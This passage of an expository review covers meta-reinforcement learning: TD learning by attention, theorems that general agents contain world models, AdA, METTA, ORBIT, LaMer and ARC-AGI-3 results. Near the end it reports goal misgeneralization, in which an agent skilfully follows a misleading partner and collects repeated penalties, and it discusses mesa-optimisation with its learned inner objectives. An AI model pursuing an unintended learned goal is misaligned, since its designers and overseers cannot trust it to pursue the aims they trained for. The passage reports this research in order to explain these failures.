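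Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense, and they contrast this with the interpretation of the two-step results. The contrast is weaker than it appears. Wang and colleagues had already doubted that their network planned, and it was a recurrent network that learned from reward, whereas Fang and Rajan's was a transformer that learned from correct answers. The interventions rule out a search through intermediate places at the moment of choice, but not planning in advance, and linking moves backwards from a reward to find the path to it could reasonably be called planning. The network clearly uses knowledge of how places connect, so whether it is model-based depends on whether the term requires an agent to simulate the future when it acts.

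### Temporal-difference learning by attention

Transformers can compute values, although the one in the mazes did not rely on stored ones. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, is the rule that corrects stored values using prediction errors. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved that a simplified transformer with suitable weights can perform one TD update per layer. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the version by Xie, Chandra and colleagues in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026). Their single-layer network writes each intermediate result into its context before computing the next.

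Each entry j in the context records one step of experience. It holds a description x_j of the state, the discounted description γx_{j+1} of the next state, and the reward R_{j+1}. A final entry holds the number 1 and the current value estimates w_k. The attention score between two entries is a sum of products of their parts, and the weights decide which parts to multiply. Suitable weights give

$$\text{score}_j = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, x_{j+1}^{\top} w_k - x_j^{\top} w_k = \delta_j$$

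so the attention score is the prediction error. Attention then adds up the state descriptions in proportion to their scores, and the network adds the result to its old estimates:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j} \delta_j\, x_j$$

where n is the number of recorded steps. Suppose the context records a move from A to B with no reward, and a move from B to an exit with a reward of 1. The exit is worth 0, and both estimates start at 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, each update moves an estimate by half its error:

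| Update | Error at A | Error at B | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The correct values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. In the second update, the error at A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the estimate for B has just risen to 0.5. Value spreads backwards from B to A, as in ordinary TD, but the network's weights never change.

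This construction uses *linear attention*, in which scores can be negative. Ordinary transformers use *softmax* attention, which turns scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, so a score cannot serve directly as an error. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a network that computes the errors from the contents of the entries and uses attention to weight each error's effect on a given state by how similar the states are. The paper proves that the estimates approach the true values as layers and experience increase, provided that more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to records of that same state. With γ = 0.9, that is more than 95 per cent.

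### Whether training finds such weights

A construction shows that a network could do something, not that a trained network does it. In *One for All*, for example, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) set the attention weights by hand and trained only the scaling coefficients that control how far each layer moves the estimates. Prediction errors fell in all five domains of simulated robot-arm tasks, which included sliding a plate and pressing a button. A network adjusted on one domain generally worked on three others, but transfer to the button task failed because that task needed a different setting for how quickly similarity between states falls off, and the construction keeps this setting fixed. The experiment shows how widely one set of suitable weights can be used, but not whether training would find them.

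Both papers by Xie's group also prove that their hand-built weights minimise a training loss in the limit of many updates and, for softmax attention, unlimited experience. Training that reached those weights would then stay there. But the proofs do not show that gradient descent will reach them from a random start, or that no other weights do equally well. They also cover only networks in which most of the weights are fixed, nearly all of them at zero.

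The evidence about training comes from their experiments on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard problem for testing value estimates. In the chain-of-thought study, Xie and colleagues left every weight free and trained on 5,000 sampled problems. On average over ten runs, the blocks of weights predicted by the theory grew stronger and the rest stayed small. In the softmax study, they fixed some weights so that the network could not overwrite its record of states and rewards. The predicted pattern emerged again, with positive weights on the reward and the next state's value and a negative weight on the present state's value, but only after attention had become fairly concentrated on matching states. The weights they display come from the point in training when the resemblance to the theory was greatest, which was not necessarily the end.

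In these cases training did produce a TD procedure, but under conditions that favoured it. The networks were tiny, the training loss was built from TD errors, and the task was only to estimate the value of a fixed policy, without choosing any actions. Fang and Rajan's transformer was trained to name the best action in a maze, not to estimate values, and it learned a compass and a set of labels instead of a TD procedure.

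## The argument that a general agent must contain a world model

Probes and interventions can show what one particular network has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer who sees only its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. The proof relies only on the agent's competence, so it holds whatever the agent's design or training.

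The idea goes back to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a controller follows a deterministic policy. A controller that takes the same action in every state meets that condition without modeling the system.

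### The agent, its goals and the error bound

The environment in the 2025 theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of actions. The agent observes the full state.

The agent receives a goal as an input instead of rewards. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals are chains of these, to be completed in order, or several chains joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

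The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. Its *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which its success rate on a goal can fall below that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal in 80 per cent of runs, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it in at least 60 per cent. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to some depth n.

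Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let p with a hat be the observer's estimate of it. For any n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent's failure rate δ falls or the depth n of the goals it can handle grows. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if its failure rate stays within the same limit on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. The possible error can be several times larger than their probability, so an agent may know nothing about them and still meet the conditions.

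### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose that braking on a certain bend makes the racing car skid with probability 0.3, and that an observer wants to discover this number from the agent's choices. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives. The agent can flash its headlights and then brake on the bend ten times with at most k skids, or it can sound its horn and then brake there ten times with more than k skids. Its first action commits it to one alternative. After that it only has to keep returning to the bend, since it cannot change the chance of a skid. The best it can do is choose the likelier alternative at the start:

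| k | Chance of at most k skids | Chance of more than k skids | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | horn |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | horn |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | headlights |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | headlights |

A perfect agent switches to the headlights at k = 3, so the observer's estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, because at k = 2 and k = 3 the worse alternative is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The estimate could then be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model.

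The first action counts as one subgoal, and each attempt adds two, one for braking on the bend and one for the outcome, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 in this example, the observer needs 84 attempts from a perfect agent, or a depth of 169. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.5, the required depth is 337.

These goals are also complicated because they must cover every possible sequence of outcomes, and ten attempts have 1,024. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, simplified them to pairs of chains, such as skidding on all r attempts or avoiding a skid on all s attempts. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n. Cifuentes also extended the original result to agents that choose at random, provided that they fail less than half the time. An agent allowed to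 fail half the time could toss a coin for every first action, and its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

The proof assumes an unusual kind of competence. Cifuentes observes that an agent could achieve these goals by moving at random after its first action, because there is no time limit and it would eventually return to the bend. Only the first choice requires knowledge, because the agent must compare two probabilities to make it. The goals are in effect questions about the environment, so it is less surprising that an agent able to answer them all must have the information. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to achieve the goals quickly.

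### Extracting a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For agents trained on 500 steps, raising the maximum goal depth from the lowest setting, 10, to the highest, 600, reduced the average error of the recovered probabilities from 0.171 to 0.155. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the same change reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper goals helped very little with the agents trained on 500 steps, presumably because most of the error was in what those agents had learned.

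Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average, which suggests that the method works under weaker conditions than the proof requires. But each agent was designed to build an explicit model from its experience and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, but it does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

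A second theorem in the same paper concerns *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, an observer can learn nothing from its choices about the size of any transition probability. To choose well, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is, so it doesn't need a world model. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer can't rule out any value by watching what the agent chooses.

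### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related result from different premises. Their agent has one fixed objective and makes a single decision, while the environment changes. The changes are *local interventions* or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable, for example by fixing or shifting its value, independently of the other variables.

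A simple example shows how the observer can learn a probability from the agent's decisions. A technician must decide whether to replace a part that is faulty in 30 per cent of machines, and earns 1 for each correct decision and 0 otherwise. With no other information, the best decision is to keep the part. The observer then announces that someone has broken the part in a random fraction q of the machines. The share with a faulty part becomes 0.3 + 0.7q, which passes one half when q is about 0.286. If the technician starts replacing parts at that point, the observer can calculate the original 30 per cent from q.

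The same method can reveal causes. Suppose faulty machines also tend to be hot. Ordinary records cannot show whether heat causes the fault or the reverse, so the observer announces that someone has heated every machine and repeats the test. If the switching point moves, heat affects the fault.

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can recover the causal graph, which records what directly affects what, along with its probabilities, for every variable that influences the agent's success. This result holds for almost all decision tasks of this type if the agent chooses optimally after every such change to its environment. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

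| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the environment | the goal |
| What the agent is told | which change has occurred | which goal to pursue |
| Decisions | one, with no effect on the variables that determine success | a sequence, each of which can change the state |
| What an observer can recover | causes and their probabilities | transition probabilities |

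Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If heat and faults appear in the same time step, an agent can plan well from their joint probability without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know which is the cause when someone interferes with one of them.

The causal result seems closer to meta-reinforcement learning because the rules vary and the agent adapts, but its agent is told in advance exactly what has changed, whereas a meta-trained agent has to find out. The result also assumes a single decision that does not affect the relevant surroundings. This fits one pull of a bandit but excludes mazes and most other Markov decision processes, though Richens and Everitt expect their theorems can be extended to these. Even then, the agent would have to cope with changes to every relevant variable. The two-step task of Wang and colleagues would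 not meet this condition because only the good room varied.

### Does the argument cover agents that adapt?

Both theorems are about the information an agent contains. Richens and colleagues state that theirs proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could pass the skid test with a stored list that assigns the horn to low values of k and the headlights to high ones. The list encodes the probability 0.3, but the agent never predicts a skid. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a list of answers to every possible goal would be impossibly long. It is reasonable to expect a compact network that can handle every goal to have some general way of predicting outcomes, but the theorem does not establish this, because the few goals that its proof needs for each transition could fit in a list.

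The test doesn't apply to most of the meta-trained agents described so far. An RL² agent, for example, pursues whatever reward its current task provides and has no input for specifying a different goal. It may still have a world model, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Memory raises a further difficulty. Suppose an agent that does accept goals has just started on a new track and thinks braking on the bend is equally likely to have a skid probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of at most two skids in ten is 0.49, and the chance of at most three is 0.58. The agent therefore switches to the headlights at k = 3, just as an agent certain of 0.3 would. The observer infers a skid probability of 0.3, which is wrong for both kinds of track.

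If the agent now brakes three times and skids twice, it becomes 93 per cent sure that the track is the slippery one. Its switch moves to k = 5, and the observer's estimate becomes 0.5. The weights are the same in both tests, so the model the observer recovers depends on both the weights and the current memory. Clearing the memory removes most of what is specific to this track. The observer would also have to restore the same hidden state before every question, so that earlier questions did not add to the agent's experience.

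The uncertain agent does not meet the theorem's premise, so it is not a counterexample. On the safer track, its choice of the horn at k = 2 succeeds 7 per cent of the time, whereas the headlights would have succeeded 93 per cent. Its failure rate relative to the best policy is therefore about 92 per cent, although no agent in its position could have known better. The theorem uses the best policy for the actual environment as its standard, and an adaptive agent can approach that policy's performance only after it has explored.

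Two extensions of the theorem come closer to covering an agent that does not yet know its task, but neither covers it fully. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. But this assumes a single set of transition probabilities, and an agent early in its lifetime may be weighing several. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partially observable environments, where an unknown task can count as a hidden part of the state. However, the extension still requires every state to be reachable from every other, which fails when an agent cannot drive from one kind of track to another within a lifetime. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which concerns decisions under uncertainty, is also about *selection theorems*, which derive what an agent must be like from what it can do.

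### Brooks's case against representation

The best-known argument on the other side comes from robotics. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them from parallel layers that each connected perception directly to action, with no central system to form a picture of the world and pass it to a planner. He also argued from evolution that movement, perception and survival took some 3.5 billion years to develop, while expert knowledge is only a few thousand years old. He concluded that moving and acting in a changing world was the hard part of intelligence, and that representation was "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system.

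Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, whose view they summarise as "the world is its own best model". They reply that no agent can become capable of a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. In their view, this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a world model.

The two positions conflict less than this suggests. Brooks was arguing about how to build a robot and divide it into parts, whereas the theorem concerns what an observer could infer from an agent's choices. If a robot made of Brooks's layers met the theorem's conditions, the information would be spread across the layers, and there would still be no central model. His robots did not have to meet those conditions, because nobody gave them long chains of arbitrary goals. For immediate goals, the result on myopic agents supports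 his position.

A robot that treats the world as its own model looks again whenever it needs information. That strategy fails on the goals in the proof because the agent must commit with its first action, before it has seen any outcome. Many everyday tasks let an agent look first and correct itself later, and the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent limited to such tasks needs a model.

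How the goals are defined also matters. Cifuentes defines them by the real state of the environment, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. Goals defined by what the agent observes can require much less knowledge of the environment. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so no observer could recover those probabilities from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know about its environment when its goals concern only what it can sense, as was the case for Brooks's robots.

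## How far adaptation reaches beyond the training tasks

The theorems about world models assume an agent that can handle a wide range of goals. Meta-training has to produce such an agent from a limited set of tasks, and Bayes-optimal behaviour on those tasks does not guarantee good performance on others. An agent that adapts well in training may have learned a general way to find out what works, or it may only recognise which of a few familiar tasks it faces.

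### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose an agent has five levers and a lifetime of ten pulls. In each training task, only one lever gives a reward, which is 1 on every pull. That lever is either number 1 or number 2, with equal probability. A *recognising* policy pulls lever 1 and, if that fails, pulls lever 2 for the rest of the lifetime. A *searching* policy tries the levers in order until one gives a reward, then keeps pulling it. In training, the two policies make the same pulls and get an average total reward of 9.5, so the outer loop does not favour either. If lever 3 then becomes the good one, the searching policy gets 8, but the recognising policy gets 0 because it keeps pulling lever 2 after lever 1 fails.

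More varied training would separate the two policies. If the good lever could be any of the five, the recognising policy would earn an average of 3.8 and the searching policy 8, so the outer loop would favour the searching policy.

The number of tasks matters too, because a network can memorise the answers to a few tasks but not to an unlimited number. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a transformer that was given pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. When training included only a few rules, the transformer behaved as if no others could exist. For example, if a network is trained only on lines with slopes of 1 and −1 and then given points from a line with a slope of 0.4, its predictions will move closer to those for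 a slope of 1 as it receives more points. Above a certain number of training rules, the transformer's predictions resembled those of *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules.

This result complicates the Bayesian account of meta-training. The ideal predictor for the training tasks would rely on only the training rules ever occurring, however many there were. The transformer could handle new rules only because it fell short of that ideal. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change from memorising to general learning in image classification. They also found that networks were limited more by how much memory they could use while adapting than by how many weights they had.

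Both studies gave the network its evidence. An agent that learns from reward must also collect that evidence itself, so its training tasks must be varied enough for it to learn how to explore.

### Twenty-five billion tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is the best-known attempt to provide that variety on a large scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes its training environment, a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0 that the agent sees through a first-person camera. A task combines a landscape and its objects with a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward while the goal is met.

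Each task also has *production rules*, which change objects. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden from the agent. In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A wrong guess can ruin an episode, but the objects return in the next one, and the agent still remembers what happened.

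XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. The DeepMind team combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules into a pool of 25 billion tasks. In the single-player tasks, the agent had to trigger one to four rules in sequence to produce the objects it needed. The team added irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, so an agent that tried combinations at random could make the goal impossible to reach. Episodes lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and a training lifetime had up to six of them. As in RL², the weights changed only in the outer loop, and the agent kept its memory from one episode to the next.

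### What it took to train the agent

At any given moment, most of the 25 billion tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. The team therefore used an automatic *curriculum*, which trained the agent only on an archive of tasks from which it still seemed to have something to learn. The curriculum scored each task by the size of the agent's prediction errors in the last episode of a lifetime, because large errors in earlier episodes could simply mean that the agent was exploring. Tasks with larger errors replaced those with the smallest errors in the archive. The agents learned faster and reached much higher scores than with random selection. The chosen tasks also became more complex over time, although the curriculum did not select for complexity.

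Memory was just as important. AdA used a transformer that could draw on up to 1,800 steps, or about four minutes of play. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in this world. A recurrent network that could use attention to look back at 64 stored activations recovered most of the transformer's performance. Attention also helped SNAIL learn from its past experience in mazes.

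The larger networks needed a teacher early in training. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained agent, a technique called *distillation*. A transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million without distillation, but better with it. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training, so the benefit did not come only from extra experience. The team suspects that agents learn bad representations early in training and that a teacher helps them avoid this.

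The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps. Training took five weeks on 64 specialised processors, including a week for the teacher, and the agent was still improving when it ended.

### How AdA compared with people

The first test used 1,000 new tasks generated the same way as the training tasks. On more than 80 per cent of these tasks, AdA scored higher in its last episode when it was given more episodes. In the first episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at solving tasks on the first attempt. In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then collected the right objects more efficiently in later episodes. By the eighth episode, it scored almost as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

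The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the rules worked. The team could reset AdA's memory between attempts but not a person's, so each person played each task in only one version, with one, two, three, five or eight episodes. About 19 people played each version of each task.

The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more episodes, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the players. These rates of improvement are more informative than the absolute scores, because some players complained of a delay in the controls and the team measured everyone's score against what a specially trained version of AdA could achieve.

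The comparison covers only the inner loop. AdA adapted to a new task in minutes, but its training amounted to more than a century of play, even if each training step is counted as a single frame of the simulation. The human players had years of experience with objects and video games, but only 23 practice tasks in XLand.

### Scale and its limits

The team compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on the full 25 billion. Transformers of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was greatest for larger transformers and for the tasks on which agents did worst. The team concluded that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool. The larger pool also had more than 12 times as many landscapes and ten times as many sets of goals and rules, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of more tasks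 from the benefit of more variety. In another comparison, between equally large pools that differed in complexity, simple tasks limited how much agents gained from larger networks.

Larger networks and longer memories improved scores most when the agent had many episodes to use them. The length of training lifetimes also limited adaptation. Agents trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13, while agents trained on up to 24 with a longer memory continued to adapt in lifetimes of more than half an hour. A longer memory alone did not help, because agents trained on short lifetimes had never learned to use it.

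AdA failed on a few hand-written tasks that people could solve. In one, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, which is very rarely necessary in XLand. When a trained agent demonstrated a task by controlling AdA's body for the first episode, AdA then did better than it would have without the demonstration, but not as well as the demonstrator. Some human demonstrations helped a great deal, but they could not make up for kinds of behaviour missing from the training tasks.

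The hand-written tasks still used XLand's four kinds of object, three colours and familiar types of rule. AdA could discover combinations of these that had never appeared in training, so it was doing more than recognising tasks from a list. Its failure on Spacer Tool suggests that it tried only the kinds of things that had been worth trying in training.

### New families of robot tasks

A harder test keeps whole families of tasks out of training. Meta-World, a standard collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, includes two sets for this. ML10 has ten families for training and five others for testing, while ML45 has 45 for training and five for testing. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50 per cent on the held-out families of both sets, up to about 40 percentage points higher than earlier methods.

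METTA's memory within an episode is a small neural network that continues to learn while the agent acts. At every step, the agent makes two encodings of its latest experience, k and v, and adjusts the memory's weights M so that the memory becomes better at predicting v from k:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_M\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| f_M(k_t) - v_t \right\|^2$$

Here f_M(k) is the memory's prediction and η is the step size. If the memory were a single number M that predicted M × k, with k fixed at 1 and v equal to the latest reward, this would be the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Unlike that rule, METTA has an outer loop that learns what to encode, the step sizes and the memory's starting weights. After each episode, the agent saves a summary and resets the memory to its starting weights. In later episodes it can look up the saved summaries by attention. Only the weights that serve as memory change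 during a lifetime.

To find out how much the agent gained from updating its memory during an episode, Najar and colleagues kept the memory fixed within each episode. Success rates on ML10 hardly changed. Najar and colleagues explain that the agent mainly has to identify which family a task belongs to, since it can already see where the goal is. The held-out families have no exact match in training, but the agent's internal summaries placed the new tasks close to related training tasks, so it may have treated each one as a variation on a familiar task. The agent did use its experience of earlier episodes. Without the saved summaries, its success rate on the held-out families remained around 30 per cent.

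The changing memory mattered much more when the agent had to search. In a seven-by-seven maze with a reward only at the goal, success on new tasks fell sharply when the memory could not change. With the full memory, METTA visited 45 per cent of the accessible squares, while two transformer agents visited 25 and 33 per cent. It also repeated itself less from one episode to the next. The training and test tasks differed only in the start and goal positions, so the agent may have already known the layout. The results are therefore evidence that it can learn where a goal is, but not that it can map an unfamiliar maze.

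Najar and colleagues replaced METTA's memory with several other designs, all of which learned the ML10 training tasks well. Two of them, including a standard recurrent network, did much worse on the held-out families. As with the five levers, training performance was not enough to judge which agents would handle new tasks well. The comparison with earlier methods is less certain because those methods ran with their default settings and the same limited amount of experience. Some might have caught up with more training.

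### Language models and second attempts

A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about games, tools and ordinary life, but it may still repeat a mistake on a second attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to change this, because it rewards each attempt separately.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, instead reward the model for its successes over a whole lifetime, with the record of earlier attempts in its context. Their method, ORBIT, runs four lifetimes of the same task and compares each with their average:

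$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R_j$$

R is the number of successful episodes in a lifetime, and A determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the choices made in it. Suppose the four lifetimes contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. The average is 1, so the lifetime with 2 successes has an A of +1. Training makes every choice in that lifetime more probable, including those in a first episode that failed but revealed something useful.

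Lin and colleagues trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the model had to find out which moves its opponent favoured. They then tested the models on two games not used in training, Maze and Mastermind. The model played three episodes of each game with the same hidden map or sequence. In Maze, it saw only its immediate surroundings and had nine moves per episode. In Mastermind, it had three guesses per episode to work out the sequence from feedback, so it usually had to combine clues from several episodes.

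These are the success rates in the third episode for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test game | Before this training | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The single-episode model trained on the same five games, so the difference between the last two columns shows what training across episodes added. The difference is large on Mastermind. On Maze, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, and training across episodes added ten points, a little more than two standard errors for a test of 256 mazes. The exploration results are also modest. After failing once, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new squares in the next episode, compared with 4.1 for the single-episode model and 1.6 for the original one.

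The test games were also partly familiar. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since in both a player guesses a hidden sequence and uses the feedback to choose the next guess. The model's earlier training data probably also included descriptions of both games. The experiment is good evidence that a model's tendency to learn from earlier attempts can transfer to another game, but weaker evidence that the model can learn a game whose principles are new to it.

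Larger models gained most in the third episode. Success in the first episode improved only slightly, and could even get worse for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. That would make sense if the larger model was giving up early success to gather information, but Lin and colleagues chose each model's best version for this comparison by its third-episode success rate, which favours this pattern.

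### What training adds to reflection

In LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues described earlier, the reward from each new attempt trains the model to write more useful reflections on the one before. Their results also include the original model, with and without reflections, which helps to separate the effect of writing reflections from the effect of training. The table gives the rise in success rate between one attempt and three, in percentage points:

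| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reflections | 6.1 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Original model with reflections | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Trained on single episodes with PPO | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| LaMer | 13.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

Asking the original model to reflect helped about as much as letting it try again. Training on single episodes improved its success rate on all three tasks, but further attempts added little. LaMer's gains came largely from its second and third attempts. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's action sequences were more varied than those of models trained on single episodes, though less varied than the original model's.

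The size of LaMer's lead over single-episode training is less certain. In the version that Jiang and colleagues submitted for review, the results table implies that after three attempts LaMer led the best competitor by 11.8 points in Sokoban, 19.3 in Minesweeper and 13.9 in the web shop. The final paper gives leads of 14 points in Minesweeper and 19 in the web shop, so those two figures may be swapped.

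LaMer still outperformed single-episode training when the researchers added more boxes to Sokoban or more mines to Minesweeper, though both methods did worse on these harder puzzles. It also did better on new chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the model explores through text. The researchers trained models on four types of chore, including heating and cleaning objects, and tested them on two others, cooling an object and handling two objects at once. The new chores are similar to the old ones. For example, a model that can find an object and heat it only needs to use a different appliance to cool it.

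### Models whose training is unknown

Some models adapt from experience with no publicly known meta-training. Earlier language models often explored badly even on simple bandit problems, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments GPT-5.2 did about as well on average across the two test games as their 14-billion-parameter model. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5.2's training to show whether it included practice at learning over several attempts, so the result does not establish that a model can learn to adapt without such practice.

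The same problem affects the interpretation of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the aim, and people can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent around the benchmark's release in March. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July.

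The newest results are in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model receives. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider. The Provider Adapter harness let the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its context. Both results date from the same day, so the difference shows how much the measured ability depends on how a system stores and retrieves its experience, as well as on its weights.

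Neither score shows how OpenAI's training produced the ability. It could have come from training across several attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning on many different games, or a combination of methods. The scores also don't show how much the model relies on similarities to games it has seen before. To find out, researchers would need to vary the training tasks and measure the effect on new ones, as the DeepMind team did with AdA.

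### Adapting well to the wrong aim

An agent can remain capable in a new situation and still pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. The agent did not know the order at the start, but during training it shared the world with an expert partner that visited the spheres correctly. The agent learned to follow its partner and did well.

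The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them and could still move around and avoid obstacles. A capable agent with the intended aim would have stopped following after the first penalties and looked for the correct order itself. In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the world. This was a failure of ability, unlike the test with the misleading partner, in which the agent moved skilfully but followed the wrong order.

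The reward was correct throughout training, but following the partner and finding the correct order led to the same behaviour there, just as the recognising and searching policies did on the first two levers. Training therefore gave the outer loop no evidence to distinguish the two strategies. If some training partners had been unreliable, an agent that followed every partner would have earned less reward.

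People often discuss such cases together with *mesa-optimisation*, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective could differ from the one the outer loop used to train the network. Meta-reinforcement learning is an obvious place to look for mesa-optimisation because the outer loop is designed to produce a second learning procedure.

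But a learned procedure need not be an optimiser in this sense. Fang and Rajan's transformer chose its route from labels on its memories, without searching through possible routes when it acted. The agent with the misleading partner could also have learned little more than a rule to stay close to another moving figure. Its behaviour does not show that it compared plans or represented "follow the partner" as an objective. To show that it did, researchers would have to find such an objective in the network's activations, change it, and observe the agent search for ways to achieve the new one.

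## The comparison with prefrontal cortex and dopamine

The psychologist Harry Harlow described learning to learn in monkeys in 1949. He showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, each covering a small well, and put food in only one of the wells. The monkey chose an object and took the food if it was there. Harlow then offered the choice again, placing the objects left and right at random but always keeping the food under the same one. After six choices he brought in two new objects and started over.

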